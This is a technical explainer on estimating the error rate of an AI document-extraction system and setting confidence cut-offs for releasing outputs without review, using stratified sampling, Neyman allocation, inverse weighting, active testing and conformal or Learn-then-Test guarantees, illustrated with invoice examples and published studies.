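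The reviews do give a fair error rate for the low-score group if the score alone determined which invoices people checked. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2011) makes this point about medical tests. If reviewers also pick out suppliers they distrust, even the 20% figure will be wrong. *Verification bias*, in the Catalog of Bias, suggests applying the definitive test to a random sample of participants. For the company, that means reviewing some high-score invoices chosen at random.

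### Sampling each confidence band separately

A stratum is a group of outputs that the company samples separately, such as a band of confidence scores. If stratum h contains a share W_h of all outputs, and inspectors find x_h errors in n_h outputs drawn at random from it, then:

estimated error rate = Σ W_h × (x_h / n_h)

Suppose the inspectors check 691 high-score invoices and find 7 errors, and check 309 low-score invoices and find 62. The estimated overall error rate is 0.9 × 1.01% + 0.1 × 20.1%, or 2.9%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 69 errors in 1,000 checks, or 6.9%.

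The estimate is unbiased whether or not the scores are calibrated, because the scores are used only to sort invoices into bands. Within a band, every invoice has the same chance of selection, so the sample's error rate equals the band's on average. The company knows the weights exactly because it can count the invoices in each band. Even if the scores were useless, so that 2.9% of the invoices in both bands were wrong, the estimate would still be right on average, though somewhat less precise.

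The company must fix the bands before it sees any labels. Too many bands leave too few labels in each. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, describe a case in which 100 labels were spread over 40 strata, 30 of which got two labels each, and halving the number of score bands improved the estimate.

### Dividing the checks between bands

For a sample that is small compared with each stratum, the standard error of the estimate, its typical distance from the truth, is:

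standard error = √( Σ W_h² × p_h × (1 − p_h) / n_h )

where p_h is the stratum's error rate. Proportional allocation gives each band the same share of checks as its share of outputs. Equal allocation gives every band the same number. Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, minimises the standard error:

n_h = n × W_h × S_h / Σ (W_k × S_k), with S_h = √( p_h × (1 − p_h) )

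An extra check in a stratum reduces the squared standard error by about W_h² × S_h² / n_h². At the best split, an extra check gives the same reduction in every stratum, which makes n_h proportional to W_h × S_h. For the invoices, W × S is 0.0895 in the high-score band and 0.04 in the low-score band, so 69% of the checks go to the high-score band.

| Division of 1,000 checks | High-score checks | Low-score checks | Standard error (points) | Simple random checks for the same precision |
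|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 900 | about 100 | 0.53 | 1,000 |
| Proportional | 900 | 100 | 0.50 | 1,130 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 0.44 | 1,460 |
| Neyman | 691 | 309 | 0.41 | 1,680 |

Proportional allocation barely improves on a simple random sample, because most of the uncertainty comes from variation within the bands. Neyman allocation improves precision as much as 680 extra checks would, but it requires knowing the error rates that the audit is supposed to measure.

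The gain from stratifying can disappear if the company needs a guaranteed upper bound. It can calculate an exact bound for each band, allowing each a 2.5% chance of being too low, and combine the bounds with the same weights. With 7 errors in 691 outputs from one band and 62 in 309 from the other, the bounds are 2.1% and 25%, which combine to 4.4%. The 95% upper bound from a simple random sample of 1,000 with 29 errors is only 3.9%. Adding the usual multiple of the standard error to the stratified estimate gives a bound of about 3.6%, but that approximation is unreliable when a band has only a few errors.

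Choi and colleagues use a formula that guarantees a stated accuracy whatever the error rates are. With 1,000 proportionally allocated checks, it guarantees only that the estimate will be within 4.3 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. That margin is too wide to help a company with an error rate of about 3%.

### An audit repeated 5,000 times

Choi and colleagues tested the three allocations on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, of which 80.54% were correct. They divided the answers into five bands by stated confidence and merged neighbouring bands until each had at least 25 answers. They then simulated 5,000 audits at each of five budgets, showing the estimator only the labels in the sample. Bias was close to zero under every allocation. With 200 labels, the typical error (root mean square) was:

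| Allocation | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Equal | 4.56 |
| Proportional | 2.46 |
| Neyman, using the true variation in each band | 2.41 |

By the binomial formula, a simple random sample of 200, which ignores the scores, would have an error of about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was much worse. Most answers fell in one or two bands, and equal allocation put much of the sample in bands that contained hardly any answers. Equal allocation does well in the invoice example only because there are two bands and the smaller one has far more errors.

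The simulation is good evidence that badly calibrated scores can still define useful strata, but weaker evidence about how much a company would save. It used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so nobody had to judge doubtful cases. One answer in five was wrong, so it didn't test rare errors. It also didn't test documents or live operation.

### When confident scores mislead the allocation

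Poor calibration cannot bias the stratified estimate, but it can make the allocation of checks inefficient. Suppose the model states 99.99% confidence for every high-score invoice and 80% for every low-score one. A company that took these figures literally would calculate S as 0.01 in the first band and 0.4 in the second, and would allocate 184 checks to the high scores and 816 to the low ones. Since 1% of the high-score invoices are actually wrong, the standard error would be 0.67 points, larger than with a simple random sample.

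Liu, Zou and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They used human judgments that earlier researchers had collected. In one set, 19 question-answering systems had each answered the same 1,000 questions, and people had marked whether the cited evidence supported each answer. The scores came from an automatic checker, and each simulated audit used 250 labels per system.

Sampling proportionally from ten score bands more than halved the squared error for at least ten of the 19 systems, compared with sampling without bands. This gain is much larger than in the invoice example, where errors are rarer and two bands separate them less well. After stratification, also using the scores to adjust the estimate could further reduce the squared error by at most about 5%, even with the best possible fixed linear adjustment.

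Using the scores to decide how many labels each band received lowered the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the scores in the top band were almost 1, which implied that nearly every answer there was good. The rule therefore cut that band's labels from 25 to 5, although people had rejected 23% of its answers.

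The researchers also found that pushing the stated probabilities further towards 0 and 1 increased the squared error in 26 of 27 tests, while pulling them towards the middle reduced it in 20. They recommend starting with proportional allocation, and a company comparing vendors has a further reason to do so. Score-based allocation improved most of the individual estimates, but at 100 labels per system it picked the wrong system as the best 14.2% of the time, against 10.1% for proportional allocation.

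### Learning the allocation from a pilot

The company can estimate the error rates from a small pilot and then allocate the remaining checks. Choi and colleagues drew ten outputs from each band and added half an error and half a correct output to each count, so that a band with no errors would still show some variation. Ten high-score invoices will contain no errors 90% of the time, and the adjusted error rate will then be 4.5%, far above the true 1%. If two of the ten low-score invoices are also wrong, the resulting split is about 817 high-score and 183 low-score invoices. Its standard error is 0.43 points, close to the best possible, so even a crude pilot can help.

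The pilot makes the final calculation more complicated. If the pilot happens to find few errors in a band, that band receives fewer further checks, and the lucky pilot counts for more in the band's average. If the pilot finds many errors, the extra checks dilute them. Averaging all the labels therefore tends to make the error rate look too low. Choi and colleagues avoid this by counting the m pilot outputs as they are and using only the second sample to estimate the remaining N − m outputs in the band:

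band's error rate = (pilot errors + (N − m) × error rate in second sample) / N

This estimate is unbiased but uses the pilot labels inefficiently. In tests by Liu, Zou and colleagues, it had about 19% more squared error than an ordinary proportional sample of the same total size, even when the final allocation was also proportional. When the allocation was learned from the pilot, averaging all the labels gave lower squared error than the ordinary sample for 14 of the 19 systems. But the bias of this average reached 1.83 points, and its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time.

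*TS-Neyman* (2026) describes a method that updates the allocation as labels arrive. The invoice company has an easier option because it audits every month. It can use June's results to set July's allocation before anyone checks a July invoice. If that allocation is out of date, July's estimate will be somewhat less precise but still unbiased.

### Unequal chances and inverse weights

The company can also give each invoice its own chance of selection. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), the counterpart of Neyman allocation for single items is a sampling probability proportional to the square root of the item's contribution to the variance. As long as the company records each inclusion probability, it can estimate the error rate by inverse-probability weighting:

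estimated error rate = (1 / N) × Σ (1 / π_i), summed over the errors in the sample

Here π_i is the inclusion probability of output i. An error with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 errors if it is selected and as zero otherwise, so on average it counts once. The stratified estimate is a special case. With 691 checks in the high-score band, each error found there represents 130 invoices, while each error found in the low-score band represents 32.

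An output with an inclusion probability of zero can never enter the sample, and weighting cannot correct for its absence. The company therefore needs to give every output a minimum chance of selection, however confident the model is. If that minimum is very low, the estimate remains unbiased but becomes unstable.

Suppose staff check all 10,000 low-score invoices and add 90 random checks among the 90,000 with high scores. Each error in the small sample then stands for 1,000 invoices:

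| Errors among the 90 | Chance of this result | Estimated overall error rate | Apparent share of errors with low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 3.0% | 67% |
| 2 | 17% | 4.0% | 50% |
| 3 | 5% | 5.0% | 40% |

The true values are 2.9% and 69%. Even after more than 10,000 checks, one invoice can change the estimate by a percentage point. The most likely result is no errors, which would lead the company to believe that all the errors are among the low-scoring invoices.

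Cronin and Vickers found this weakness in published medical research. In one study of a cervical cancer test, 122 of the 435 participants had the definitive examination, and the test was reported to catch 100% of cases after correction for verification bias. If the examinations had found one more case among women with a negative test, the corrected figure would have been 70%. In a simulated study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the definitive test, the true AUROC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86.

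### Active testing

Active testing uses a second model, called a surrogate, to predict where the model under test will do badly, and selects those items more often. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, draw one item at a time and multiply its loss, a measure of how badly the model did on it, by a weight:

v_m = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × ( 1 / ((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1 )

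N is the number of items, M the planned number of labels, m the position of the draw, and q_m the chance the drawn item had of being selected on that draw. If every remaining item has the same chance, all the weights are 1. An item with a lower chance has a higher weight.

In their main tests, on four short-text classification datasets, the estimates had 32% less error than random sampling (the median over models, datasets and budgets). A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model ten times larger. But the tests measured a loss that depends on the model's confidence in each answer, so the reduction may not apply to a simple count of wrong answers.

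One combination of surrogate, model and dataset did badly. Berrada and colleagues found that 75% of the 45 items with the highest loss were mislabelled in the dataset, and removing the high-loss items solved the problem. A mislabelled item of this kind looks easy to both models, so it probably had a small chance of selection and a large weight if drawn. The invoice company faces the same risk, because an inspector's mistake on one high-score invoice can count as 130 errors.

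Later work suggests that weighting each item separately is too fragile for models that write free text. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the weighted method to such models, and it did no better than random sampling on any of four public test sets. They blame items on which the surrogate is confident and the tested model is not, because these are rarely selected and have very large weights.

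Their alternative returns to strata. A smaller model answers each question ten times, and the method sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning. Each group of N_h questions then receives labels in proportion to:

N_h × ( √(a_h × (1 − a_h)) + 0.75 )

where a_h is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. The square root is never more than 0.5, so no group's sampling rate can exceed another's by more than two-thirds, apart from rounding. The added 0.75 works as a floor. It protects the groups in which the smaller model always gives the same answer, whether or not that answer is right.

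This method matched the precision of random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels, a modest saving. The comparison between allocation rules is noisy. At one budget, the method appeared to beat the theoretically best allocation by five points, which is almost certainly due to chance. All the questions had answers that a program could check.

Liu, Zou and colleagues compare active methods with proportional sampling within score bands, a fairer baseline than random sampling for a company that already has scores. RobustASI, a published active method, beat its own random-sampling version on 18 of the 19 question-answering systems, but it beat proportional sampling on only four. Another method, ASI, beat proportional sampling on seven. RobustASI also controls only the expected number of labels, and about 48% of its runs used more labels than budgeted.

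### Daily measurement at Pinterest

Weighted sampling is in routine use outside document processing. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the image-sharing platform Pinterest had run daily for over a year to estimate what share of all views went to content that breaks a given rule. Such content is rare, so a simple random sample would contain very little of it.

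The company's safety models already give each item a risk score s. If an item had C views that day, its chance of selection is proportional to:

C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the draw, and setting both to zero gives every item the same chance. The small constant ε is the floor. New items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so they can also be sampled. A language model labels the selected items, and people check a random subset of its labels. The estimate divides each item's contribution by its selection probability.

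Adding the risk scores to sampling by views multiplied the share of rule-breaking items in the sample by 6.0 to 11.4 in three policy areas. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day in each area, the system can typically detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% of the usual rate. When engineers replace the scoring model, they run the old and new versions side by side and check that the estimates agree within their uncertainty, since a worse scoring model should widen the intervals without shifting the estimate.

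These figures come from Pinterest's own staff, who keep the actual rates confidential. Finding more violations in a sample does not prove that the estimate is more precise, and the direct comparison of interval widths comes from a simulation with invented data. Dobi and colleagues acknowledge that a few heavily weighted items can sway a day's estimate when violations are very rare, and they keep the sampled items so people can examine those cases.

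They also monitor the effective sample size, a common measure of how uneven the weights are. If a_i is an item's views divided by its selection probability, it is:

effective sample size = (Σ a_i)² / Σ a_i²

The formula can be misleading as a measure of precision. For the Neyman sample of invoices, with each invoice counted once, it gives 830, although that sample is as precise as 1,680 simple random checks. The formula does not account for whether the heavily sampled group is the one with more errors. It is more useful as a warning when its result suddenly falls.

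An invoice company could use each invoice's amount instead of views. The result would be the share of money on wrong invoices, which may matter more to the company than the share of invoices that are wrong.

### Splitting the budget between measuring and finding

The closest evidence on dividing a budget comes from tax. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and separately audits returns that look suspicious in order to collect money. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They replayed the random audits from 2006 to 2014, choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000:

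| How the 600 were chosen | Extra tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted amounts, with a model estimating the rest | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Mostly highest predicted amounts, estimate from a small random part | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| Weighted draw from risk strata | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |

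The second method found the most tax, but its estimate was consistently wrong. The third is unbiased in theory, and Henderson and colleagues attribute the 4.3% to the small size of its random part. The weighted draw found nearly as much tax as the other targeted methods, and its estimate varied much less than the third method's because every audit contributed to it. These results come from a replay of past audits of tax returns, where, unlike with invoices, a few large cases can account for much of the money.

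The invoice company can combine the two jobs more simply by making the 400 invoices with the lowest scores a separate stratum and checking all of them. Their inclusion probability is 1, so each counts once and they add no sampling error. If half of them are wrong, the company finds 200 errors. Neyman allocation divides the remaining 600 random checks into 423 for the 90,000 high-score invoices and 177 for the other 9,600 low-score ones. These checks find about 37 more errors.

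In total, the company finds about 237 errors, compared with 29 in a simple random sample of 1,000. The standard error is 0.52 percentage points, about the same as the 0.53 for the simple random sample. If the company drew the 600 from the whole month without strata and left the other 400 out of the estimate, the standard error would be 0.69.

Spending all 1,000 checks on the lowest scores would find at least 312 errors, assuming that the next 600 invoices are no better than the rest of the low-score band. So measuring the error rate means leaving at least 75 errors a month unfound. The company can reduce that number by accepting a less precise estimate:

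random checks needed = ( Σ W_h × S_h / target standard error )²

The sum excludes the stratum that the company checks in full. A target of 0.5 points requires about 645 random checks, and a target of 1 point requires only about 160. But only about 114 of those 160 would fall in the high-score band, which would leave a 32% chance of finding none of the band's 900 errors. The company should therefore also set a minimum number of checks for that band, and the 299 from the zero-error rule would be reasonable.

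## Setting a confidence cut-off for acceptance without review

The sampling plans above assumed that 90,000 of the month's invoices had high scores and went out without review. This requires a cut-off, the score above which an invoice needs no review. Staff will have to check thousands of correct invoices if the cut-off is too high, and errors they would have caught will go out if it is too low. Selective prediction is the study of how to choose the cut-off from labelled examples so that the error rate above it stays within a stated limit, even if the scores are badly calibrated.

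### Trading coverage against selective risk

In 1957 C. K. Chow described a character-recognition system that could decline to answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the idea to modern neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Their system accepts an output if its score is at least t and otherwise answers "don't know". At the invoice company, a "don't know" sends the output to the review queue.

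Raising the cut-off t lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged. It lowers selective risk only if the score ranks correct outputs above wrong ones. If the score has an AUROC of 0.5, the company can send more invoices to review, but the ones it accepts without review will be no more accurate.

Geifman and El-Yaniv use the scores only to put outputs in order. They sort the labelled examples by score, start with a cut-off in the middle, and calculate the exact upper bound on the error rate above it, as in the first section for a random sample. If the bound is within the target, they try a lower cut-off, and if not, a higher one. With 2,000 labelled examples this takes 11 steps, and they allow each step an eleventh of the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion.

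They tested it on photographs, allowing a 0.1% chance that the true error rate would exceed the target. With a 2% target on ImageNet, coverage was 59% when the model could make five guesses per picture and 26% when only its top guess counted. In every test they report, the error rate on held-back pictures was below the bound. They used about 25,000 labelled pictures to set each ImageNet cut-off, far more than most companies will have for their invoices.

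### The add-one rule

Many developers use a simpler procedure, which Gurram calls folklore. They choose the lowest cut-off t for which:

(1 + errors scoring at least t) / (1 + labelled outputs scoring at least t) ≤ target

The added ones allow for the next output, which might be an error. Suppose the invoice company labels 2,000 invoices drawn at random and wants a selective risk of at most 1%:

| Cut-off | Labelled invoices at or above it | Wrong | Add-one rate | Chance of so few errors if 1% are really wrong |
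|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 1 | 0.33% | 1.7% |
| 0.98 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 2.9% |
| 0.97 | 1,300 | 7 | 0.61% | 5.3% |
| 0.95 | 1,600 | 12 | 0.81% | 19% |
| 0.92 | 1,750 | 16 | 0.97% | 42% |
| 0.90 | 1,800 | 18 | 1.05% | 56% |
| None | 2,000 | 58 | 2.95% | over 99% |

The add-one rule sets the cut-off at 0.92, which releases 87.5% of the invoices. The evidence for that cut-off is weak. If 1% of the invoices above 0.92 were wrong, a sample with no more errors than this one would still turn up 42% of the time (last column).

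The rule is just as lenient with small samples. It treats a 1% error target as met after 99 correct invoices in a row, whereas the zero-error rule requires 299. If the true error rate is 1%, 99 invoices will all be correct 37% of the time.

### Testing each cut-off like a batch

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a cut-off as a series of hypothesis tests. For the invoices it works as follows:

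1. List the candidate cut-offs before looking at any labels.
2. For each one, assume that the selective risk is above the target, and calculate the probability of finding so few errors if it were exactly at the target. With n labelled outputs at or above the cut-off, k of them wrong, and a target of a, this is P(X ≤ k) for a binomial count with n trials and error rate a.
3. Keep the cut-offs for which this probability is small enough, with an allowance for having tested several.
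4. Use whichever of these releases the most.

Step 2 is an acceptance plan that treats everything above the cut-off as the batch. With a 1% target and a 5% consumer's risk, the test allows up to four errors in the 1,000 labelled invoices above 0.98, which is the plan (1,000, 4). Above 0.97 the plan is (1,300, 6), and that cut-off fails because the table shows seven errors.

The allowance in step 3 can take two forms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of cut-offs, here seven, so each has to pass at 0.7%, and none of the invoice cut-offs does. Fixed-sequence testing starts with the highest cut-off and works down, testing each at the full 5% and stopping at the first failure. The company would release a tier that breaks the target only if the first bad cut-off in the sequence passed. The chance of that is at most 5%, so no further correction is needed, provided the company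 fixed the order in advance. The invoices pass at 0.99 and 0.98 and fail at 0.97, so the company uses 0.98 and releases half of them.

That is much less than the 87.5% under the add-one rule, but the company now has a guarantee that, in at least 95% of cases, a cut-off chosen this way will have a true selective risk of 1% or less.

The test does not control the producer's risk, so a company with few labels loses coverage. If the true error rate among invoices above 0.97 is 0.54%, the rate in the sample, the plan (1,300, 6) will reject that cut-off more than half the time. More labels would make this less likely. The zero-error rule also requires a minimum number of labels, even for a tier with no errors.

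### Risk held only on average

The add-one rule comes from a related method. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, show how to keep an average loss below a target if the loss for each output can only fall as the cut-off rises. One such loss counts 1 when the system releases an output that is wrong and 0 otherwise. The rule for N labelled outputs is then:

(1 + released errors) / (1 + N) ≤ target

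The denominator includes all outputs, even those sent to review. If the company wants wrong payments to be at most 0.5% of all invoices, the 0.97 cut-off passes at 8 / 2,001, or 0.40%, and the 0.95 cut-off fails at 13 / 2,001, or 0.65%. With the 0.97 cut-off, the company should release at most 500 wrong invoices a month on average. An accounts department may well care more about this figure than about selective risk, because it tracks the money lost more closely.

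Selective risk doesn't meet the condition, because raising the cut-off can remove a correct invoice from the tier and leave the wrong ones, which raises the error rate. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that the method may miss its target by almost any amount when the loss can rise as well as fall. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) likewise describes the method as bounding only a non-selective loss.

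The add-one rule can accept a cut-off that misses the target. Suppose the confidence score does not predict errors and 1.2% of invoices are wrong at every cut-off, so no cut-off meets a 1% target. There is still a 30% chance that the 99 highest-scoring labelled invoices are all correct. If they are, the rule accepts a cut-off there, and 1.2% of the invoices the company releases will be wrong.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, show that the average error rate among released outputs can exceed the target even when the highest-scored outputs are all correct. In their example, the most confident tenth of outputs are all correct, the next tenth all wrong, the next 40% correct and the last 40% wrong. With 25 labels and a 20% target, a rule slightly stricter than add-one gives an average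 error rate of 20.8%. They calculated this figure from every possible split of the labels among the four bands, so it contains no simulation noise.

In practice the average usually comes out close to the target. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that the excess is at most:

2 × max(a, 1 − a) × E[K] / (n + 1)

Here a is the target error rate, n is the number of labels, and K is the largest number of places the cut-off moves in the ranking when one example is left out. K is small when the score ranks examples well. On ImageNet, with 1,000 labels and a 10% target, the estimated excess over the target was 0.6 percentage points. In tests by Wang and colleagues on three public question sets, the uncorrected rule's average error was at most 20.3% with a 20% target.

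The average is therefore a minor problem compared with the variation around it. A company sets its cut-off once, from one set of labels, and may use it for months. A good average over all the cut-offs it might have chosen helps little if its own cut-off is a bad one. Guaranteeing only the average also doesn't necessarily increase coverage. Wang and colleagues developed a corrected rule that guarantees the average, but Learn then Test released more answers than that rule in 51 of 60 comparisons.

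### A trial on 800 receipts

Gurram's study tested these guarantees on documents. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 13,859 fields from the OCR text of 800 receipts in CORD, a public dataset. Only 49.0% of the fields were correct. Gurram set a 10% target for selective risk and split the receipts at random 40 times, each time using half to set the cut-off and half to test it. All fields from a receipt stayed in the same half.

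With so many wrong fields, even a perfect score could release only 49.0 / 0.9, or 54%, of them at a 10% error rate.

The scores combined five signals: the model's stated confidence, agreement between three samples, whether the value appears on the page, how well it matches the text there, and a separate model's judgement of whether that text supports it. If a value such as "2" matched several places equally well, Gurram divided its match score by the number of places. A simple version combined the signals using logistic regression, with one weight per signal, and a more flexible version used decision trees.

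Gurram identified three ways in which the add-one rule goes wrong on documents.

Clustering produced design effects of 1.84 to 2.45 across the study's three document sets, so the labelled fields carried only about half as much information as their number suggests. On an earlier set of 6,901 fields, the error rate in the accepted tier averaged 10.5% and exceeded the 10% target in half of the splits. Clustering mostly adds variation between splits, so the average is only slightly too high. When Gurram divided the fields into many small groups and gave each its own cut-off, the average error rate rose to 12.2% and 78% of splits exceeded the target.

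Fitting a flexible model and its cut-off on the same fields makes the error rate above the cut-off look lower than it will be on new fields, because the model partly memorises its training examples and gives low scores to errors it has already seen. When Gurram trained the decision trees and set the cut-off on the same fields, the rule released 41.6% of fields with an error rate of 12.7%, and it missed the target in 95% of splits. Training on half of the calibration receipts and setting the cut-off on the other half lowered the error rate to 9.2% and the share of fields released to 26.6%. Logistic regression has too few weights to memorise much, so a developer who starts with it may not notice the mistake until switching to a more powerful model.

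**Tied scores.** A software fault set one signal to zero for every field, leaving only 257 different scores in the calibration data. Near the top were two groups, of 221 and 183 fields, with identical scores within each group. A cut-off has to accept or reject such a group whole, and the smallest set it could accept contained 245 fields, of which 11.4% were wrong. No cut-off could therefore meet the 10% target. Gurram confirmed the cause by zeroing the same signal in an intact dataset, which reduced coverage under a stated-probability guarantee from 3.0% to 0.1%. Ties reduce coverage without making the released fields less accurate. They are a particular problem when the score is the model's stated confidence, because models repeat the same few figures.

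After fixing these problems, Gurram measured how much each kind of guarantee allowed the system to release:

| Guarantee at a 10% target | Coverage | Average error rate in the tier | Splits above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| With 90% probability, assuming independent fields | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| With 90% probability, corrected for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
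| With 90% probability, by document | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

A company using the rule that produced the 31.8% figure would have had almost an even chance of missing its target, even though that figure looks best. Gurram calls the figure an operating point and uses "certificate" only for guarantees with a stated probability.

Learn then Test sets a separate cut-off for each of three groups of fields, sorted by how clearly the value appears on the page. The 90% applies to each group separately. Requiring it for all three at once reduces the 17.1% to 16.0%. The clustering correction divides the number of labelled fields by the design effect before the test, so 400 fields count as roughly 190.

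The last row treats the error rate among each receipt's accepted fields as one observation. Only this row's assumption, that receipts are independent, fits how documents arrive. It also bounds a slightly different error rate, because a receipt with two accepted fields counts as much as one with twenty. In 19 of the 40 splits, this test accepted no fields. When Gurram also kept the data for training the score fully separate, the test's coverage dropped to 0.6%.

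The table overstates how much coverage is lost by requiring a guarantee, because the 31.8% comes from the decision trees and the other rows from logistic regression. With logistic regression and the same three groups, the on-average rule released 21.2%, so moving to a 90% guarantee with independent fields reduced coverage by about four percentage points.

For a company with a few hundred labelled receipts like these, 14.0% is probably the most useful figure. The correction for clustering is approximate, but no split exceeded the target. The by-document test is too weak at this sample size to be of much use.

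Gurram then froze the on-average procedure and ran it once on each of two other models' extractions from the same dataset. It released 16.7% of fields from Claude Haiku 4.5, with a 9.3% error rate, and 14.9% from Qwen2.5-14B, with a 9.9% error rate. Error rates stayed within the on-average limit, but coverage was about half as high as before because these models' confidence was less informative. The stated-probability tests released at most 0.5% of fields on either model. On an easier set of forms, where 67.6% of fields were correct, the on-average procedure released 49.1% of fields and a stated-probability test released 28.0%.

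Three people checked 149 accepted fields (see the first section) and found two errors, or 1.3%. The automatic labels marked roughly one accepted field in ten as wrong. At that rate, the 149 fields would have contained about 14 errors. Gurram attributes the gap to overly strict labels, since 21% of the receipt fields they marked wrong were correct and none they marked correct were wrong. But removing a fifth of the errors would only lower the rate to about 8%. False alarms may be more common among confident fields, which would explain the rest of the gap.

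### A bank's test on invoices and order forms

Jin and colleagues, at the Singapore bank OCBC, combined more evidence from outside the model and released far more fields. Their system computes 34 measurements for each extracted value, in three groups:

- Perception covers whether the print is legible and whether OCR software reads the same text.
- Layout covers whether the value is where that field usually appears on similar past documents. The system retrieves the 50 most similar pages for comparison.
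- Validation covers format, arithmetic such as net plus tax equalling the total, and whether a second model extracted the same value.

A set of decision trees turns these into one score, and Learn then Test sets the cut-off. When the two models disagree, the system keeps the value with the higher score. The bank's staff set a separate cut-off for each type of field. Separate cut-offs should also reduce the clustering problem, since an invoice normally has only one total and one due date.

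They tested the system with Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The models' own signals, stated confidence and agreement between five samples, had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.74. The full system reached 0.92 to nearly 1. The table shows the share of fields released:

| Public test set | Fields correct | Stated confidence, 10% target | Full system, 10% target | Full system, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
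| DocILE (real invoices) | 52–54% | 0.1–1.6% | 49.4% | 28.1% |
| FATURA (synthetic invoices) | 60–64% | 0.1–7.0% | 72.3% | 68.4% |
| VRDU (advertising order forms) | 63–64% | 0.1–2.9% | 70.8% | 41.3% |

At the 5% target, stated confidence released at most 1.5% of fields on any of the sets.

On the synthetic invoices, which come from clean, repeated templates, the system released almost as many fields as the target allowed. Gemini got 63.9% of the fields right, so a 10% error target allows at most 71% to be released, and the system released 70.5% before the second model's answers came in. The real invoices are a better guide for an accounts department. On those, tightening the target from 10% to 5% cut coverage by more than two-fifths.

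Neither the 5% nor the 10% error target is strict enough for payments. The invoice company processes a million fields a month. If it released 28.1% of them at a 5% error rate, about 14,000 wrong values would enter the accounts system. If it released 49.4% at a 10% error rate, about 49,000 would. If every field on an invoice came from a tier with 5% errors, between 5% and 40% of invoices would contain at least one error, depending on how often errors fell on the same invoice. Even 5% is above the 2.5% break-even rate for checking in the earlier example of Deming's cost rule, so the company would save money by reviewing every field it had released. Jin and colleagues call a single wrongly approved amount or account number a critical financial and compliance error.

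These targets suit the test sets, where between a third and a half of the fields were wrong. A company whose model gets 99% of fields right already meets a 5% error target without a cut-off. It would want a target of about 0.1% for amounts, and the results above don't show what coverage it could expect at that level. By the zero-error rule, it would also need at least 2,995 labelled examples for each kind of field with its own cut-off.

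All three datasets are public test sets, and the study reports no results from the bank's own documents. Some of the errors may also be harmless. The scoring ignores capitals and punctuation in names but otherwise requires an exact match, so "Acme Ltd" for "Acme Limited" counts as wrong.

### What voids the guarantee

Learn then Test assumes that the labelled outputs and the future ones are independent draws from the same population. The methods that control risk on average need only exchangeability, meaning that every order of the outputs is equally likely, so the next output is as likely as any labelled one to be an error. These assumptions don't depend on how good the model is, but they fail if the documents change or if the labelled outputs came from a different source than the future ones.

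A change in the inputs can push the accepted tier's selective risk above its target even if the model, the scores and the cut-off stay the same. Suppose 95% of the tier is digital files with an error rate of 0.5%, and 5% is scans with an error rate of 6%. The selective risk is 0.78%, within a 1% target. If a new client sends paper invoices and scans grow to 20% of the tier, the selective risk rises to 1.6%. *Conformal Risk Control* includes an extension for changed inputs, but a company would have to know what had changed to correct for it. Changing the model or the prompt has a similar effect, because it changes the scores.

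**New templates.** A cut-off set on last month's invoices hasn't been tested on suppliers who start this month. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their layout evidence adds little when no similar page is on file. They expect such documents to get low scores and go to review, and say that truly new templates are rare in a bank's daily work. Low scores are plausible for a layout that looks strange, but less so for one that looks familiar and prints, say, the previous balance where other suppliers put the total. The guarantee also covers only the tier as a whole. A tier of 50,000 invoices can have a selective risk of 0.8% even if 30% of one supplier's 500 invoices are wrong, because those 150 errors add only 0.3 percentage points to the tier's error rate.

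Staff corrections from the review queue are the easiest labels to collect, but they are useless for setting the cut-off. Every invoice in the queue scored below the current cut-off, so using only these labels introduces verification bias.

Old records have a less obvious version of the same problem. Jin and colleagues suggest that financial institutions can use their large stores of approved historical documents as labels. If the system released some of those documents without review, the records contain its undetected mistakes, and a comparison against them will count those mistakes as correct. Even if 1% of the released invoices were wrong, the comparison could find no errors. The bank's staff also mention a better source, the mandatory sample checks on processed items, including those approved automatically. These checks are suitable if the items are chosen at random.

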